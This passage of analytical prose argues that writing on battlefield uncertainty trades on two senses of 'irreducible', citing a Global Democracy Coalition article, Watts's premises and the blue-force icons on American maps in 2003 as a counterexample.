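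Much of this writing depends on the ambiguous word "irreducible". The Global Democracy Coalition's article, for example, opens by using it to describe battlefield uncertainty. Watts's premises support that claim if it means that uncertainty can never reach zero, but if it means that nobody can reduce uncertainty, the blue icons on the American maps of 2003 were already a counterexample.
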